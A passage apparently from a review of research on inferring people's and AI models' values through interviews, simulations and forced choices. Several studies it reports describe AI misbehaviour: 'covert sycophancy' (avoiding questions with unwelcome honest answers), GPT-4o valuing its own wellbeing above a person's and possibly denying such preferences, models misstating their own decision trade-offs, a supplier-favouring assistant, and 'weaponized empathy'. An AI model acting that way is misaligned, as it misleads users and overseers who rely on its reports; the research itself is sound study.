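The two results are compatible, mainly because GATE's questions were much closer to its test. Its interviewer asked when stealing bread is acceptable and then predicted judgements about stealing bread. The hour-long interview, however, covered a person's whole life, and its test covered 25 situations the interviewer knew nothing about. An interviewer who hears that loyalty matters to someone can't tell from that alone whether she would report a dishonest colleague who is also a friend.

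Li and colleagues also tested GATE against baselines that were easier to beat. They compared it with GPT-4's guesses before the interview and with other ways of describing a preference, but not with the majority answer. Some of GATE's gain could have come from learning what people in general think about bread or email addresses. Researchers could test for this by giving the model another participant's interview.

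How much an interview appears to help also depends on the scoring method. Suppose an interview raises the probability that the model gives to the right option from 20% to 35%, but the model still gives another option a higher probability. This would improve a GATE score, but it wouldn't change the score on Su and colleagues' multiple-choice dilemmas, which counted only whether the model chose the right option.

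On moral questions, GATE was no better for predicting a person's answers than a paragraph the person had written alone. Li and colleagues call their bread-stealing task "very simplistic", and answers to harder moral questions would probably be no easier to predict.

Su and colleagues recommend asking people how they have handled trade-offs similar to those the researcher wants to predict. An interviewer could ask the woman what she did the last time her father's hospital appointment clashed with her work, instead of how important family is to her. This advice is plausible but untested. Su and colleagues' four fixed questions already did this to some extent, for example by asking for a principle the person usually follows and a time they broke it, but the answers did not improve the predictions.

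### Agreement with experts

A profile is an interpretation, and even experts interpret the same interview differently. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews in which human interviewers asked residents of China about their hopes, anxieties and families. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently identified the most prominent values in each interview. They used a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which groups 58 specific values under ten broad ones, such as security, achievement and tradition. The experts' agreement was 0.389, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

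Kostina and colleagues took the three values with the most votes as the right answer for each interview. To see how well a model could be expected to do, they also scored each expert against the others. The experts averaged 58.2%, or between one and two of the three values. Of the four openly available models, the best, Qwen3, averaged 56.6%, and the weakest, a small DeepSeek model, scored 24.9%. Choosing three of the ten values at random would average 30%.

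Ranking the values was harder. On a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, the experts scored 52.0 and Qwen3 scored 37.1. A model like this may therefore be good enough to suggest which values to discuss with someone, but not to decide which should take priority. Newer and larger models might do better, but the comparison did not include any.

All four models named security more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the difference might reflect something the experts missed or a bias from the models' training. The experts could check by rereading the passages that led a model to choose security. Combining the rankings of three models raised the score by about 9.5 points over the average single model, but combining them would not correct their shared emphasis on security.

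Kostina and colleagues also varied the prompts to see whether a model's answers changed most for the values on which the experts disagreed. The two were only moderately correlated, at 0.46 for Qwen3 and less for the other models. Answers from Qwen3 and Llama varied less between prompts than the experts' answers varied between experts. Getting the same profile from several prompts therefore does not show that the interview supports only one reading.

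### Whether people recognize themselves

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked people to judge a model's descriptions of them. The 20 participants, whose average age was 23, talked with a chatbot called Day for about a month about their work, friends and daily lives. Each then spent two hours examining what a model had inferred from the conversations, using a method they call the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

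VAPT tests a model in three ways. The model identifies topics that seem to matter to the person and shows them with the messages it relied on. It then tries to answer new questions as the person would, such as what love means to them or what the wealthy owe to others. Finally, it fills in a 57-item questionnaire about values on the person's behalf and explains its answers. The person has already filled in the same questionnaire, so the investigator can compare a chart of values based on the person's answers with one based on the model's.

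By the end, 13 of the 20 people were convinced that AI can understand human values. But when all 20 compared the model's chart of their values with one based on their own answers, without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their answers. So at least eight people were convinced even though they liked the model's chart less. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

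The person's own chart shows how they describe themselves, so it is not a neutral standard, and people may simply recognize their own description. Still, the result shows that being impressed by a model is different from finding its account accurate. Participants most readily accepted the model's imitations when the model expressed something as strongly as they would have. A chatbot could match a person's tone while getting the content wrong, and Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them.

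More conversation with a person may not make predictions about them more accurate. One participant in the hour-long study, who was also an author, asked an assistant that had months of memories of them to predict their answers to the 25 dilemmas. It scored 38.8%, compared with 62.8% for GPT-5 with the interview. This is a single case, and this participant was the one GPT-5 predicted best in the first group.

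### How asking can change the answer

An interview can also change the values it is meant to measure. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three dilemmas taken from real requests for advice online. Each set a person's own interests against obligations to others. In one, someone was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city, though their partner liked where they lived. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and rated how closely 19 short descriptions of people matched them, which showed what they valued at that moment.

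AI was involved only in the second dilemma. 150 people discussed that dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers instructed the model to help people think without recommending anything, and their prompt named no values. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated considerations already in the dilemma. The text appeared on the same screen and under the same "Thinking partner" label.

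Rahman and colleagues calculated how much weight people gave to personal values, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as security and care for others. Conversations with ChatGPT shifted people towards personal values by 0.43 points on a six-point scale relative to the control group, compared with 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These effects are small to medium (0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations). Most of the change came from people valuing their own success and status more. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

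The control group read AI text too, so these numbers measure what conversation added to reading, not the whole effect of using AI. The people who conversed with the AI spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and the extra time to think may have contributed to the difference. How much they liked or trusted the AI did not predict how far their priorities moved, so an investigator could not detect the effect by asking people what they thought of the interviewer.

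Li and colleagues had checked whether GATE influenced people and found no sign of it. People interviewed by GPT-4 gave roughly the same mix of answers to the test cases as people who only wrote a paragraph. But GATE's interviewer just asked questions, whereas every conversation in the later experiment began with a request for the main considerations. Someone's ratings of abstract values may also change while their judgements about particular cases stay the same.

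An interviewer should avoid suggesting considerations the person has not raised. The investigator should also have the person answer some of the test cases before the interview and the rest several days later. If she answers them all right after the interview, it may have shifted both the profile and her answers in the same direction, making the profile look more accurate than it would a week later.

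### Signs that an interview has failed

An interview has failed if the resulting profile predicts the person's decisions no better than the majority answer does, or if another participant's profile predicts those decisions equally well. In either case, an assistant that acts for that person should ask what they want instead of relying on the profile. Su and colleagues give the same advice about any value-laden choice.

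Some failures are visible in the transcript. When Li and colleagues tried the open model Mixtral as the interviewer, one person mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about almost nothing else for more than ten turns. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about how running could build resilience for a disaster.

A person may also state a rule and then break it. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer can catch this by testing each rule on a case before adding it to the profile. People seldom notice on their own that their stated rules differ from their judgments. Participants who wrote a paragraph about the articles they liked gave it an average of 5.3 out of 7 for how well it covered their preferences, but only 3.9 after they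 saw the test articles.

If a small change in the prompt produces a different profile, the profile depends on the wording more than on the person. The small DeepSeek model in the expert comparison had this problem, with an agreement of only 0.128 between its answers to different prompts.

Predictions that are more consistent than the person are also suspect. People took the same side on both dilemmas in a pair 33% of the time, but GPT-5 predicted they would do so 48% of the time when given the full interview and 60% of the time when given no information about them.

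The investigator should also check whether the model makes the same kind of error for different people. When GPT-5 had suitable evidence but still reasoned badly, it tended to predict that people would follow rules, avoid conflict and meet every obligation. For example, it predicted that people would talk things over with the friend who kept cancelling, but they had chosen to withdraw or set a limit. If the woman has said that she cannot keep caring for her father herself, and the model keeps predicting that she will find a way to satisfy everyone, its predictions probably reflect its own defaults rather than her values.

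## Studying the values of large groups of people

Some decisions, such as how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion, depend on what many people value. Language models can interview thousands of people to learn what they volunteer about their values, help a group write shared statements that its members will accept, or answer questions in people's place. Those simulated answers are only predictions, so an investigator has to check them against what real people say.

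### Interviewing thousands of people

Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that instructs its language model Claude to conduct research interviews. Researchers give it a goal and their hypotheses, then edit the questions and conversation plan it drafts. The tool interviews each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, making up follow-up questions as it goes. Afterwards it extracts answers to the research questions and picks out quotations, and a separate AI tool finds common themes and counts how many people raise each one.

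Anthropic first tested the tool on 1,250 professionals from platforms that pay people to do small online tasks. Of these, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7. But their descriptions of how they use AI did not match Anthropic's usage data. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as helping them with tasks and 35% as doing tasks for them. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The samples contain different people, which may explain the difference. Users may also rework Claude's answers after a chat ends, or see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. Comparing interviews and usage records from the same people would help separate these explanations.

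For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same core questions, including "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and followed up on the answers. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families.

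Claude also classified the answers, assigning each person one main hope but every concern they raised. The most common hopes were doing better work (18.8%), personal growth or wellbeing (13.7%) and help with organizing life (13.5%). The most common concerns were that AI is unreliable (26.7%), that it will harm jobs and the economy (22.3%) and that it will reduce human autonomy (21.9%).

These percentages depend on the classification rules. Someone who wants AI to write her emails so that she can pick up her children on time might belong under better work or free time, but Claude had to choose one. When a classifier looked for unreliability in the whole interview, not just the answer about concerns, the share of people who mentioned it rose from 27% to 37%.

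The respondents were active Claude users who chose to take part, so the finding that 67% felt positive about AI does not describe the population of any country. Comparisons between countries are also risky. Respondents in lower- and middle-income countries were more positive, but Anthropic notes that its users there may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters. Adding respondents would make these figures more precise but not more representative.

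Another problem is that one company's model, Claude, both interviewed people about AI and classified their answers. If Claude tended to treat complaints about AI as minor, it might not follow up on them in the interviews, and might then classify those that still appeared in the transcripts as mild. People could check the classifications by labeling a random sample of transcripts without seeing Claude's labels, and researchers could check the questioning by randomly assigning some participants to a different interviewer.

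Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a conventional survey. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI, and weighted their answers to match the census. Respondents chose from fixed lists of hopes and harms, and 64% were worried about job loss. In the interview study, only 24.6% of North Americans raised jobs or the economy. Experience with AI can explain only part of this gap, because 54% of the Americans who use AI at work every day were also worried about job loss. The question format probably explains much of the rest, since a list reminds people of worries they would not have brought up themselves.

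The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. In the interviews, only 9.4% gave any benefit to society as their main hope, but the interviewer had asked what AI would do "for you". A survey like this is better for measuring how common a worry is, while interviews can uncover the reasons behind it and hopes that nobody thought to list.

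*Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026) argues that Anthropic's tool can collect qualitative data but cannot do qualitative research. The Penn State researchers object that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in its large study. They also argue that an AI interviewer carries out fixed instructions and misses what people leave unspoken. An interviewer's life history can affect what people disclose, and an AI has none. For example, someone who grew up poor may talk more openly about debt with an interviewer who did too. The AI also cannot reflect on how its own assumptions shaped the findings, which the researchers consider part of a researcher's job.

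Anthropic could answer the first objection by publishing the prompts. Testing the claim about disclosure would require an experiment that compares human and AI interviewers. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute, instead compares AI interviews of American adults with standard surveys. The AI interviews drew richer answers but also seemed to polarize opinions slightly.

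### Finding statements a group can share

Counting hopes does not show what to do when people disagree. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed a way to find which values a group considers wisest in a given situation. Each participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider.

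Suppose a man answers with the slogan "abortion is murder". GPT-4 asks him about a similar choice in his own life and what he paid attention to when he made it. It leaves out anything that was only a means to an end and writes the rest on a "values card". His card might describe helping the girl find people with more life experience who can give her perspective. He can edit it until he is satisfied.

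GPT-4 next looks for pairs of cards where one value might improve on the other, and writes a story about a fictional person who moves from the first value to the second. Participants read three of these stories and judge whether the person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. If a majority agrees, the program adds an arrow from the old value to the new one, which applies only to that kind of situation. The values and arrows make up the "moral graph".

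The program finds the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. Suppose participants judge that value A is wiser than B and that D is wiser than A. In a simple count, A and D tie, with one judgment in favor of each. PageRank ranks D higher because it also passes on to D some of the support A received for being judged wiser than B.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The process took participants a median of 15 minutes and produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair. The researchers also compared PageRank with a direct count of votes. The value "informed autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered having an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in the direct count.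 They take this as a sign that the method can bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though a few such cases are weak evidence.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could introduce bias. Researchers could check for this by having GPT-4 write each story in both directions and showing the two versions to different people. If majorities approved both versions, the arrow would not be evidence of which value participants think is wiser.

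Another system, the Habermas Machine, looks for a statement that a group can endorse. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of the group first writes an opinion on a disputed question, such as whether to close a town centre to cars. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains, a language model then drafts several statements, and a reward model predicts how strongly people would endorse each one. The members criticize the result, and the system revises it.

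*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the experiment in April and May 2023. They rated the AI's statements higher than those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. The AI's revised statements also mentioned minority objections. Just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, where 50% would mean no preference. This advantage is modest, but the system was based on Chinchilla, a model far weaker than current ones.

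It is less clear what such a statement reveals about people's values. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the system's aim as "common ground", meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Residents who want more parking and residents who want none might all accept that the town centre should be pleasant and easy to reach. Klingefjord and colleagues found a similar vagueness in an earlier project that had the public vote on principles for AI, where one of the winning principles was "The AI should always do the right thing". To check whether group members agree on more than the wording, an investigator could ask each of them separately what the agreed statement implies for a particular street and see whether their answers conflict.

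Critics have also questioned the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that choices about training data, what to optimize and how to combine opinions already contain a view of what deliberation is for. Successfully replicating the experiment would not resolve these objections.

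A practical limit is that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This would work only if a model could predict what the participants would say.

### Answering in people's place

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested whether a model would choose the same kinds of lives as people. They used 28 stories that each describe a fictional person's whole life, including work, family, hobbies and death. In an illustrative story not used in the test, a folk musician plays in a band with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death, paired the stories, and asked people which life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907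 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American.

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. The paper reports these results as correlations of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

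A single person's choice is a poor guide to what others would choose, partly because people are inconsistent. When people saw the same pair of lives again four weeks later, they chose the same one only 74% of the time. GPT-5.4 was more consistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that if people were consistent, 80% of them would choose the same life in the average pair. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 matched the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and in 92% when it reasoned first, with a standard error of about 12 points. Their figures imply that a majority vote of five people would predict another person's choice about as well as GPT-5.4's immediate answers, and that a vote of nine would do about as well as its reasoned answers.

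The researchers also used the choices to calculate how much income people would trade for other things. For a longer life and less hardship at work, the amounts calculated from GPT-5.4's immediate answers were within 50% of the human amounts. Those calculated from its reasoned answers were off by 50% to 150%, even though the reasoned answers predicted individual choices better. A model setting that works well for one purpose may therefore work badly for another.

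GPT-5.4 predicted how a typical American would answer rather than how the individual respondent would. Its predictions did not meaningfully improve when it was also given the respondent's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight questions about attitudes.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and did so again two weeks later. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and had it answer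 the survey as that person.

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that in the original test, these simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. A later revision of Park and colleagues' paper repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
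| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview simulations now score 87% on the original scale. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so most of that 87% requires no knowledge of the individual. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the most common answer's score and people's own consistency a simulation closes. Simulations using the interview close half of this gap, and those using both the interview and survey answers close two thirds.

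The interviews helped with the survey questions, although they had not helped in Su and colleagues' study, probably because the survey was closer to what people had talked about. The transcripts contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The interviews did not help with the economic games, which were more like Su and colleagues' dilemmas. None of the Claude simulations predicted a person's choices in the games better than the average choice of all participants did.

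In pilot tests, the AI interviewer's transcripts were as useful for predicting survey answers as those of trained human interviewers. This is relevant to Cotter and colleagues' criticism, though such prediction is not what they mean by understanding people.

A simulated population can also be misleading when most of its individual answers are right. Even when the simulations were based on interviews and survey answers, their answers varied less than the real ones and overstated the link between people's opinions and their ideology. The simulations also exaggerated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on an estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed. Three of the authors have since co-founded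 a company that develops such simulations, but the paper reports these problems in detail.

### When a simulated answer is evidence

If a model reproduces the result of a published poll, the investigator learns nothing new about people, because the poll may have been in the model's training data. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting GPT-5.4's choices before they published their survey results. The training data surely included a great deal about money, work and death, but it could not have included the survey's answers to these pairs. The model's agreement with people is therefore evidence that it can apply what it learned in training to new choices of this kind.

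Information in the prompt can cause a similar problem. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Where a transcript still states the answer, the simulation only repeats what the person already said. This can save time, but it does not show that the model could predict the person's views on subjects the interview did not cover.

An investigator can also run the model without any information about the person and compare its answers with the simulation's. A simulation that agrees more with this generic version than with the person is mostly repeating the model's defaults. In a test that Park and colleagues took from Peng and colleagues (2026), simulations based on demographic details agreed with the generic version 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic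 version 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

Simulated answers to a new question are evidence about people if the same model and prompt have already predicted unseen human answers to similar questions in the same population, and have done so better than always guessing the most common answer. An investigator with 200 questions could ask several hundred people 40 of them, chosen at random. If the model predicts those answers well, its answers to the other 160 are reasonable estimates. Without such a comparison, the simulated answers are hypotheses. Researchers have simulated a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 AI agents, but the size of the simulation is not evidence that real people would behave the same way.

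Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest using models to study people whom nobody can survey, such as past generations or communities without internet access. Simulations of these people are also the hardest to check. The life-story study tested only adult Americans, so its success is weak evidence that models can simulate a society that left few written records, or whose records came mostly from a small educated class.

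## Profiling an AI's values from its answers and actions

An investigator can study a target model with the same kinds of evidence used for people. She can ask the model what it values and have a second language model sort the answers. She can also make it choose between options, using a program that poses thousands of pairs and turns the results into scores. To study ordinary use, she can have a language model read the target's conversations with users and label the values in them. Most of these methods need only black-box access.

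### What a model does in ordinary use

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's model Claude expresses in conversation. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and had a language model remove those that were mainly factual, which left 308,210. Claude then read each remaining conversation and gave short labels to the values its replies expressed, including values the replies never mentioned. If a user complained that their role at work didn't suit them, the label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggested reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggested using the mismatch to learn new skills.

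To protect users' privacy, no person read these conversations. The labelling model left out private details. The researchers discarded any label that came from only one or a few conversations and audited the rest. Discarding these labels also removes rare behaviour, which a safety team may care about most.

Using this method, the researchers found 3,307 distinct values and grouped them into five kinds: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and truth), social, protective and personal. The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These five values made up nearly a quarter of all labels, while three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500.

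Many of the rarer values depended on the task. Huang and colleagues compared how often each value appeared in a task with how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology.

The values Claude expressed also varied with what users said they valued. Claude often expressed "authenticity" when users did, but responded to "deception" with "ethical integrity" and "honesty". It strongly or mildly supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. It stated its own values more openly when it resisted, so refusals may reveal a model's priorities better than routine help does.

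A few labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", conflicted with Claude's training. These labels led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The method is useful for finding such cases even if the rest of the profile is unsurprising.

Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because few people would object to the label "helpfulness" on a helpful reply, and it doesn't show whether the labels missed anything. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in Claude's replies, and that conversations alone cannot fully determine the underlying values. The shopping assistant that secretly favours supplier A would probably get the labels "helpfulness" and "transparency", since each of its recommendations would look reasonable by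 itself.

The profile also depends on what Claude's users ask about. If more people asked for relationship advice next month, "healthy boundaries" would appear more often even if the model hadn't changed. An investigator who wants to compare two models should therefore give both the same requests.

### Choices between states of the world

Forced choices give the investigator control over the options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model prefers an outcome. In their formula,

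P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses x half the time. If they differ by as much as the square root below the line, it chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time. The formula closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model but allows each outcome its own amount of noise.

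Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, and did so better for larger models. GPT-4o's ranking changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after a long software task.

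The rankings contained some disturbing trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To compare lives across countries, the researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from a given country. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, saving one person from the first has the same utility as saving ten from the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers note that a model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

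These ratios depend on the fitted curves and on how the researchers treat answers that follow an option's position instead of its content. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked "A" in both orders of the options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B". Averaging over the two orders gives a 50% choice rate. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as an expression of indifference, but a model that had not compared the options would produce the same rate.

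### Choices between tasks

The researchers describe their method in that experiment as mainly one of stated preferences, because the models only said which description they preferred and did not receive what it described. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models from ten companies start on whatever they chose. The paper uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, without assuming that a model feels anything.

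In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Three jobs were tedious (sorting, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models, but the trend was statistically significant only among models that always reason before answering.

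In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and added 20 "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, they let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would prompt similar texts. A third experiment offered 180 work tasks from nine industries.

Wang and colleagues report the results as Elo scores, a scale best known from chess. Elo scores are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, and a gap between two options converts into a choice rate as follows:

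choice rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

With a gap of 200 points, a model would choose the higher-scoring option about 76% of the time, or 1 / (1 + 0.316). A gap of 600 raises this to 97%. For the woman who picked fruit over cake on 80% of days, the gap between the two scores would be about 241 points.

Leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, followed by requests to explain a concept and to troubleshoot a problem. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements scored well below average in all 20 models. A model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring categories were typically over 600 points apart.

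These categories differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also labelled 514 questions on 15 features, including grammar, the asker's apparent sophistication, the emotional tone and how much specialist knowledge an answer required. They then estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The last column shows four of the largest effects as choice rates.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | How often a model would choose it over a comparison question |
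|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

The comparison question is identical except that it has the reference level of that feature. Models also preferred well-written questions and questions from people who seemed distressed.

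Wang and colleagues call it "covert sycophancy" when a model avoids unwelcome truths by picking a different question instead of flattering the user. A company that tests only for flattering answers would miss this, because it assumes that the model has to answer.

The evidence for these features depends on who labels the questions, for example by judging that an honest answer would be unwelcome. The 20 models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 across features, and the models disagreed most about whether a question was ambiguous. The main results use each model's own labels to explain its choices. When the researchers used the majority's labels instead, the effects correlated with the original ones at 0.64.

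The two sets of labels differed most for obscene questions and those with unwelcome answers. The researchers think this strengthens their case, because a model strongly avoids a question that it considers obscene even when other models do not. But a model might be more likely to apply a negative label to a question it tends to avoid for another reason. Human labels would help distinguish these explanations.

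The preference for leisure has a similar problem. In the comparison of categories, only the leisure questions were written by a language model. Models might prefer them because of their subjects or because of how language models write. Researchers could test this by having the same language model rewrite the questions in the other categories.

The order of the options also strongly influenced some models' choices. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's bias towards the first option was worth 964 points, so it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks more than 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues randomized the order and removed the bias from their scores, but an auditor who always listed the options in the same order could easily mistake the bias for a value.

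### When the answers and the choices disagree

If a model's description of its values matched its choices, an investigator could save time by just asking. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two match in medical decisions. Four model configurations, including two settings of GPT-5, estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and separately chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

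Suppose a model must either diagnose an illness or rule it out, with no option to defer, and the probability of illness is p. Ruling it out has an expected harm of p times the harm of a missed case, and diagnosing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. A model that starts diagnosing at a probability of 20% therefore treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If its stated ratio is ten to one, it should start at about 9% instead.

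The models' choices were partly coherent, but all of the models had trouble describing the trade-off that best explained those choices or switching to a different one when the prompt specified it. A hospital that asks a model how it weighs missed cases might therefore get a sincere-sounding answer that misdescribes the model's decisions, even if nobody trained the model to hide anything.

This method relies on the model acting on the probability it reports. If it reports 20% but acts as if the probability were 40%, the real ratio is 1.5, not 4. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probabilities in several ways, and the results did not differ significantly. That makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because choices alone never determine both what an agent wants and how it decides.

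The size of the disagreement also depends on which answers the investigator allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. They got the stated ranking by asking which of two values mattered more, and the revealed ranking from the actions the models chose in 3,000 written dilemmas. They scored how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

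When models had to pick a side in both the stated-preference test and the dilemmas, agreement between the two tests varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the stated-preference test, and left those answers out of the ranking. Agreement rose in most models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them.

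The rise occurs because leaving out questions on which a model has no settled view keeps only its firm judgements. If a model firmly puts truthfulness above creativity but is undecided between truthfulness and privacy, forcing it to choose between the latter two adds noise to the ranking. In the dilemmas, however, some models gave neutral answers nearly every time, so their rankings depended on the few remaining choices. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect too little evidence to rank the values rather than contradictions in the model's answers.

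An investigator could thus make the same model look consistent or inconsistent by changing the answer options. She should choose the options before seeing any results and report how many answers were neutral. Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers, but they suggest that researchers model them explicitly instead.

Even the "revealed" choices in *Mind the Gap* were responses to stories. Wang and colleagues object to an earlier experiment of this kind because a model that reads about a runaway trolley is not plausibly deciding anyone's fate. By their standard, both rankings in *Mind the Gap* would be stated preferences. A reader comparing two studies of the gap between stated and revealed preferences should first check whether the model's choices had any consequences.

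### Varying the options step by step

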